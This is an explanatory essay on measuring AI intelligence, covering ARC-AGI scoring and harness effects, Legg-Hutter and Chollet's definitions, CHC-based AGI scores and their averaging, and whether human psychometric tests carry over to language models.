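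Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The correlation was 0.15 higher on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing that information is missing. In recent commercial releases, BBQ is often the only bias result that a company reports.

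Desai and colleagues are cautious about these results because they assigned the labels themselves, often from vague descriptions, and several labels are broad. "Bias" or "safety" may cover several things that need not rise and fall together, so weak agreement between tests does not prove that any of them is badly made. The researchers also did not remove the general dimension of ability before comparing benchmarks, so the correlations would look the same if reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities that developers had improved at the same pace. The findings did not change when they split the models into those released before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that release date explains all of them.

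### Choosing the weights

A single number can also be useful when it doesn't measure one underlying trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up points for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not correlate. The total is useful because each sign matters for the baby's care, whether or not a single trait causes them all.

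Artificial Analysis can defend its index in the same way, as a basket of things worth doing well, though "intelligence" is then a misleading name for it. A basket should be judged by whether its weights suit the person who uses the score. If all the benchmarks agreed perfectly, any weights would give the same ranking. They agree well enough that Zhu could predict about 77% of the variation in economic scores from an average of the other benchmarks, and the weights matter for the remaining variation. Epoch AI's index depends much more on the general factor than Artificial Analysis's does, because its formula assumes one.

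The choice of weights can change a single model's score considerably. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 with equal weights. A firm that wants a model mainly for office work could give knowledge work 70% of the weight and the other three categories 10% each, which raises the score to 34.8. If coding gets the 70% instead, the score is 21.8. Two models with the same total, as Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Luna had in August, could have quite different scores under new weights.

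## ARC-AGI: intelligence as learning new tasks efficiently

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are visual puzzles and games based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. The Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI indices, by contrast, summarise what models can already do. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and a yearly competition. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 70.3% with different software around it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

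### A formula for universal intelligence

Chollet was partly responding to an older and more abstract definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

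- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from what it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that answers each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

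Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. They give the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a complicated environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even simple patterns in other environments. Its universal intelligence is therefore lower than that of a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

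Υ can be approximated but not computed exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the bigger obstacle is computing K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that is still running will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates Υ by testing agents on a random sample of environments.

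The value also depends on a choice of computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for chess, the game has a short program, so Deep Blue's best environment gets a large weight. Switching machines can lengthen programs only by a fixed number of bits, but 20 bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called the measure "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole total, although nearly all environments are more complex.

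### Skill that a developer can buy

Universal intelligence also doesn't account for how an agent achieved its performance. An agent whose makers had programmed in good strategies for the million simplest environments would score well and hardly need to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that with enough training data or hand-written knowledge, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task they know in advance. Such skill reveals little about how the system would handle a task they did not foresee.

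A machine's skill is easily mistaken for intelligence because skill is evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other tasks. Deep Blue's engineers did that learning for it. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task can never demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire a broad range of new skills.

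Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks. This efficiency depends on three quantities. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts a task. Experience is what it learns from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that practice leaves out. If a child practises adding two-digit numbers and the test contains sums of the same kind, the simplest method that fits the practice sums also solves the test, so the difficulty is zero. It is higher if the test requires carrying and the practice sums never did.

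In simplified form, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Suppose two systems reach 80% on an unfamiliar board game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. System A started with 10% of the information in a full solution and got another 10% from practice. System B started with 30% and needed another 50% from practice. A's result is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1), or 2, and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.5. An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie, but on Chollet's definition A did four times as well. The full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, and it measures information by the length of programs, so it is no more computable than Legg and Hutter's.

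The two definitions also differ on whether intelligence should be measured relative to humans. Legg and Hutter thought it a strength that their measure has no human bias. Chollet replies that any measure needs a range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range anyone can currently assess.

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai later made a similar distinction in *Defining Intelligence* (2024). They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. Achievement is what someone has learned through instruction, such as the material tested in a history exam, and expertise is very high skill in a narrow field after long practice. They concluded that the usual ways developers train and test AI produce evidence of achievement and expertise more than of intelligence. A high score on a puzzle test could reflect any of the three, depending on how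 many similar puzzles the system had already seen.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one either, and he agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, a hospital hiring a surgeon should judge candidates by how well they operate, however many operations they needed to learn.

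### Puzzles with a few examples

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 benchmark, shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In each pair, the same rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest of several shapes. A task counts as solved only if every square is right, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

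The puzzles are meant to require only core knowledge, psychologists' term for a grasp of objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry. They contain no words or learned symbols. ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice and keeps others private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved every task.

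ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two people solved it. This shows that some untrained people can solve each task, but not that a typical person would score 100%.

These two versions keep part of Chollet's definition. The rules are new, and everyone gets the same few examples, so practice within a task is roughly equal. But the score measures only the skill part of the formula, not how much a system learned before the test, and developers have reached similar scores in very different ways. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test tasks. A language model trained on much of the internet that also scored 44% would rank the same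 on a leaderboard.

Hand-written priors can also produce some skill. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks at $0.000035 per task.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with games. A model sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to try actions to find out what it controls and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test models, and 55 private games for its competition.

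ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the model took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25%. With 25 actions it gets 64%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, caps the score for a level at 115%. Each level's weight is proportional to its number, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels, each in the baseline number of actions, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%, for that game.

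The human baseline is stricter than average human performance. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed a level, which excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

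In this version, the score now accounts for part of Chollet's "experience", because a model that needs less exploration does better. It still doesn't account for prior training or the amount of thinking between moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) unintentionally shows how prior knowledge can raise the score. An agent running on GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42. A player with a manual needs few actions, so an action count can't distinguish that player from a fast learner. The hidden games are meant to prevent this, and they do so as long as nobody has a manual for them.

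### From 3% to 100%

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%, and the winner of the competition, in which systems run offline on limited hardware, had scored 24%. A year later the winning entry scored 91.25%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the 95.8% figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

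Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began near zero and rose faster. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and that GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, a new record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

By then OpenAI had investigated why its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing so badly, and traced much of the problem to the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes a test. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept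 the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Without any retraining, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

(The Decoder compared the 38.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, but the official figure is for the semi-private games. The fair comparison is with 13.3%.)

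Chollet's response was to distinguish two kinds of harness. Software that someone built to beat the benchmark, or that contains knowledge of its format, is off limits. General settings that any customer can use are acceptable, provided that developers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize has since published two results where it can. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reported the rest:

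| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness and 2.5 with the adapter. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since two models that solve nearly everything can't have very different scores. But the standard harness also requires the model to decide what to write down, because it will later remember nothing else. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that this is hard. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it was 96.7% even when the model did no extended reasoning.

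The right number depends on what the score is supposed to describe. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, because everyone has the same interface, and thinks a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to succeed with it. The adapter looks fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and a model that can't is taking a harder test. If the score is meant to measure learning ability, poor note-taking is a source of construct-irrelevant variance in the 70.3%. The 100% describes a model together with its memory system, so someone who uses the model without that system should not expect the same performance.

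Other harnesses go much further. Zeng and colleagues' harness, also called Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, when the best verified score was below 8%. They ran Opus first, reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable, and kept the higher score. That is a reasonable way to build a product, but the result reflects the researchers' ideas at least as much as either model's ability. In Chollet's terms, the people who devised the strategy supplied some of the priors.

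### The ability or the format?

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize did not make that claim, but called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. It noted that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was also impressed, but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. A narrower question is whether models got better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, or just at ARC.

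There is good evidence that models learned the format of the static puzzles. In December 2024, when a preview version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training tasks. A year later, ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, using prompts that present the grids as digits and mention neither the benchmark nor any colours. But the model's reasoning referred to the digits by the correct ARC colours, such as green for 3, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. The hidden puzzles could still have been new to the model, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense, and ARC Prize could not say how much the familiarity helped.

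Small specialised systems suggest that it can help a great deal. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, though the small model presumably can't do much else. In Gignac and Szodorai's terms, it has expertise. A score in the thirties on ARC-AGI-2 therefore doesn't require general intelligence, though a general system may well reach it in another way.

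The move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 tested whether success on the earlier puzzles came from a broad ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. In December 2025, the company Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks by building its own reasoning procedure around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Three months later, no frontier model scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3's new games. If the earlier success had come from a broad ability to learn, more of it should have carried over. The harness accounts for some of the drop, but probably not most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when the harness kept its reasoning, but tripling a score of 0.51% would still give less than 2%.

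*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on perception than on planning. A person sees each grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as thousands of numbers. If later models mainly got better at reading these grids, their scores could rise steeply with little change in how well they learn.

The evidence that models gained a real ability is stronger for ARC-AGI-3 than for its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the mechanics of hidden games, which it could not have learned by memorising the 25 public ones. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. Its staff also found that Astra kept compact notes on objects, rules and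 plans in a shorthand it invented for each game, which is consistent with learning the rules. Scores on the standard harness also rose from 0.51% to 70.3% in eight months, so better memory settings can't explain the whole improvement.

Evidence from outside the benchmark is more limited. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the win suggests that the official score understated what it could learn. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the original.

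A third possibility lies between the two readings. A model trained on thousands of home-made games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 could really learn new games of that kind, including the hidden ones, without being much better at learning anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection to the whole ARC approach, warning that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Some competitors already train for the tests. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an offline system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. One submission for each benchmark used weights trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Frieder did not train on the test games, and attributes the results to a combination of many engineering choices.

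The most plausible account is that format learning explains a good part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, and that by late 2026 the best models could also learn small, rule-governed games in about as few moves as people. That is a substantial ability, and few researchers expected it so soon. But this result does not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by everything relevant that a system already knew, and a language model, unlike a human player, has trained on a large part of the world's text. Nobody has worked out how to estimate a language model's relevant prior knowledge, so the 100% score is compatible with very high or very low efficiency.

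ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will repeat the experiment. It is supposed to test whether models can invent new ideas, so it won't be a pure test of transfer. But if models with their memory intact score well in the first week, before developers can practise, the format explanation will be much harder to defend. Scores near zero, followed by another steep climb, would support that explanation.

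## Scoring AI against a list of human cognitive abilities

ARC-AGI concentrates on one ability, learning unfamiliar tasks. Another approach is to list the abilities of the human mind, test a model on each, and see what is missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) does this with a list from the psychology of intelligence. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

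### A map of how people differ

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which psychologists built from factor analyses of human test scores. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, meaning acquired knowledge. His student John Horn extended the scheme to nine or ten broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or remembering pairs of unrelated things. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing, and the top layer is the general factor, g. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, helped merge the schemes in the late 1990s. Carroll thought the evidence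 for g was overwhelming, but Horn never accepted it.

Test designers use CHC to decide what an intelligence test should cover. School psychologists use it to describe individual pupils, for instance one who reasons well but is slow to take in print. Both uses concern differences between people, and factor analysis can find an ability only if people have different amounts of it. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists when a box hides it, so a test of this would give everyone the same score and produce no factor. A machine could lack such an ability, and a list drawn only from CHC would give no warning. (Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by including tasks such as judging whether a video is physically possible.)

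AI researchers had mostly argued about "general intelligence" without consulting this literature, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these skills into ten abilities worth 10% each:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
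|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
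| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list the user gave earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
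| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Of the 30 points between the two models, 12 came from tasks with images or sound: four in visual processing, six in auditory processing and two in working memory. GPT-4 could not process either, so this part of the rise reflects new kinds of input and output more than better thinking. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in their definition and give examples, but they don't set fixed questions. Graders are left to use the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers but also means that two graders can give the same model different totals. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, so many university graduates would presumably fall short.

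In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores. The 57% therefore describes a model several generations old. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 with agent software around it would do better, especially on memory. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, think ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gaps. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

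### What one zero does to the total

GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage. A user who explains a company's accounting rules to such a model on Monday has to explain them again on Tuesday. In an arithmetic mean, high scores on other abilities offset this zero. GPT-5's percentage scores on the ten abilities are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. A system with 100 on the other nine abilities and 0 on memory storage would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can hide such a gap, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with it.

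In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for averages that penalise uneven scores. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The strictest option is to use only the lowest score.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 30 |
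| GPT-5 with storage and retrieval as one ability | 61 | 54 | 20 |
| 100 on everything except memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points and the geometric mean by 54. The larger gain seems closer to how much the improvement would matter to someone who wants a personal assistant, though the improvement would make little difference to someone who wants a letter translated.

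The strict averages also have faults. By the geometric mean, GPT-5 is no better than GPT-4, although it scores higher on seven abilities and lower on none. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the list. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities combines long-term storage and retrieval into one ability. Merging them here, with a single score of 20, raises the arithmetic mean by 4 points and the geometric mean from 0 to 54, without any change in the model.

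To avoid totals of zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive floor and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, using a slightly different set of scores that total 58. The result depends on the floor, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which floor is right. With the scores above, a floor of one millionth gives 15 and a floor of 1% gives 39.

Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic to the harmonic, which penalises low scores much more heavily. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati sees some support for the measure in ARC-AGI-2, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. But the resemblance is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores have no common unit. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights, since a system with 90% for speed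 and no memory storage would still get 9 points for speed.

### Levels and profiles

Two other frameworks give no total score. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy, has published AI Capability Indicators for nine domains. Two of these, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are about robots. The others are language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge, learning and memory (a single domain), and critical thinking and metacognition (also a single domain). Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Specialists wrote a five-level scale for each domain, with the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen writing the one for problem solving. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version because it wants more AI researchers and psychologists to comment before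 it finalises the levels.

Its ratings date from the time of GPT-4o. The best language models were at about level 3 for language, where a system reliably interprets and produces correct meanings, and ChatGPT 4o was at level 2 for social interaction. Each level describes several abilities, which makes some systems hard to place. In problem solving, for example, language models were at level 3 for accepting problems in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. A single level, like an average, can also hide a system's weaknesses. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2 for social interaction, but ChatGPT has a good social memory and no body, while AIBO has a body and is worse at solving social problems.

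*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues drew on neuroscience and laboratory experiments as well as research on test scores, so their list includes attention and metacognition, which are not among McGrew's 16 abilities. They leave out speed, which they would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

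Burnell and colleagues' main addition is a measured human baseline. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, a model's score would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but the standard is stricter than this description suggests. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would be one in 11.

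In March, scoring AI this way was still a plan. The published profiles described invented systems, and there were few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create tests for these abilities.

| Framework | Taken from psychology | Changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CHC's abilities and the kinds of task that test them in people | Leave out smell, touch and movement, add image generation and false statements, and compute a total |
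| OECD | Concepts and human tests relevant to each domain | Replaces test scores with described levels and includes robots |
| Burnell and colleagues | Faculties from several sciences, and comparison with a human sample | Rate whole systems, including their tools |

The last difference could change the memory score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and search tools as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. A model with good note-keeping software might therefore fail at memory storage under the first framework and do well under the second. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ for a similar reason.

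### Does the same question measure the same ability?

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews studies in which models reached top human levels in verbal comprehension on the Wechsler adult intelligence test, and matched or beat people on analogy puzzles such as Raven's matrices. The review warns that these results may mislead, because models also fail at tasks people find trivial.

People can infer more from a human's test score than how well that person did on the test. Lawyers who have passed the bar exam seldom invent court cases, for example, so a client who knows they passed can trust them not to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that models' exam scores encourage the same trust without justifying it. They mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases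 an AI had made up.

What the comparison needs is measurement invariance, the requirement that a test's items relate to the ability in the same way in both populations. Formally,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X stands for the scores on the items, ξ for the ability, g for the group, and F for the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with equal ability, knowing which of them are people and which are models should not help anyone to predict their answers. Sühr and colleagues use a simple version in which each item follows

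score = a + b × ability + noise.

Here b is the loading, as in Spearman's model, and a is the expected score at average ability. Invariance requires both to be the same for people and models.

Suppose a test asks people and models to repeat as many digits as they can from a list, and ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. For people, the average score (a) is 6 digits, and each standard deviation of ability adds 1 digit (b). A person who recalls 9 digits is therefore three standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 740 reaches. For models, the digits stay visible in the prompt, so a is 9 and b is only 0.1. A model that repeats 9 digits is average, and a much better model would hardly score higher. Reading the model's score on the human scale would make its average memory look exceptional.

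Psychologists check invariance in three stages. They test whether the same items group together in both populations, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the expected scores at a given ability are equal. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers cannot interpret a direct comparison of two groups' scores until the test passes all three stages.

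### Human groupings in model scores

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 54 downloadable models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Models were better than people at repeating nine digits in order (75% against 33%) but worse at repeating three digits backwards (61% against 96%). In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a colour word; the models were given the ink colour as a text label. Both groups did worse when the word named a different colour, but the models' accuracy fell much further, from 92.6% to 55.5%, compared with 97.6% to 92.5% for people.

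Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five groups by their origin in psychology, such as working memory and cognitive control. When they tried to predict the scores of model families left out of the analysis, these groups gave no reliable advantage over random groups of the same sizes. Ilić and Gignac also failed to fit a human structure of abilities to language models.

This is evidence against assuming that models share the human structure, but nearly all of the 54 models answered without reasoning first, and the largest had 141 billion parameters, so the best commercial models could behave differently. No single sample of people has taken all 13 tasks, so nobody knows whether the five groups would predict human scores any better.

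Invariance has failed more clearly on personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the factor loadings in models' answers differ substantially from those in people's. Models also tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that this tendency has shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points on the scale. Because personality questionnaires have no right answers, this failure may not extend to tests of maths or memory.

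A proper test of invariance would also need a representative sample of models, but it is unclear what would make a sample representative. Sühr and colleagues point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. These adapted models are related, somewhat like members of a few very large families, so analysing them as separate individuals treats them as more independent than they are.

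### When the wording changes

One way to compare people with models is to change a test slightly and see whether both react. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people and models rated scenarios in their original wording and in versions with small changes that altered the meaning. Human ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1. Even the ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, changed by only 1.25 points. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differed in which scenarios they reacted to. The models may have been responding partly to the familiar text. If so, their agreement with people on the original scenarios would be poor evidence of similar judgement.

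Models can also score differently on items that mean the same thing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites score differences of 5% to 20% between translations of the same questionnaire item.

People are not consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem can affect people's and models' accuracy in similar ways, so sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The evidence against invariance is that people and models react to different changes, or by very different amounts. Researchers can't collect this evidence when a model gets every question right, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports for the American law-school admission test, because there are no errors to compare with people's.

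### The list as a checklist

Defenders of a list of human abilities can reply that it implies nothing about how models work inside. Burnell and colleagues describe their taxonomy as covering what a system can accomplish, however it does so. On this view, the list is a checklist of abilities to test, and evaluators can report that a system lacks one without a theory of how systems differ.

This defence works for the zero in memory storage. It matters to users that a model cannot recall a grocery list, a face or last week's instructions, whether or not those tasks would form one factor among models. A list also makes such gaps harder to ignore. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this approach with fixing the domains in advance, so that a developer cannot pass by doing well on a favourable few. It also distinguishes the origin of CHC from the later choices of AI tests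 and weights, which the evidence for the theory does not cover.

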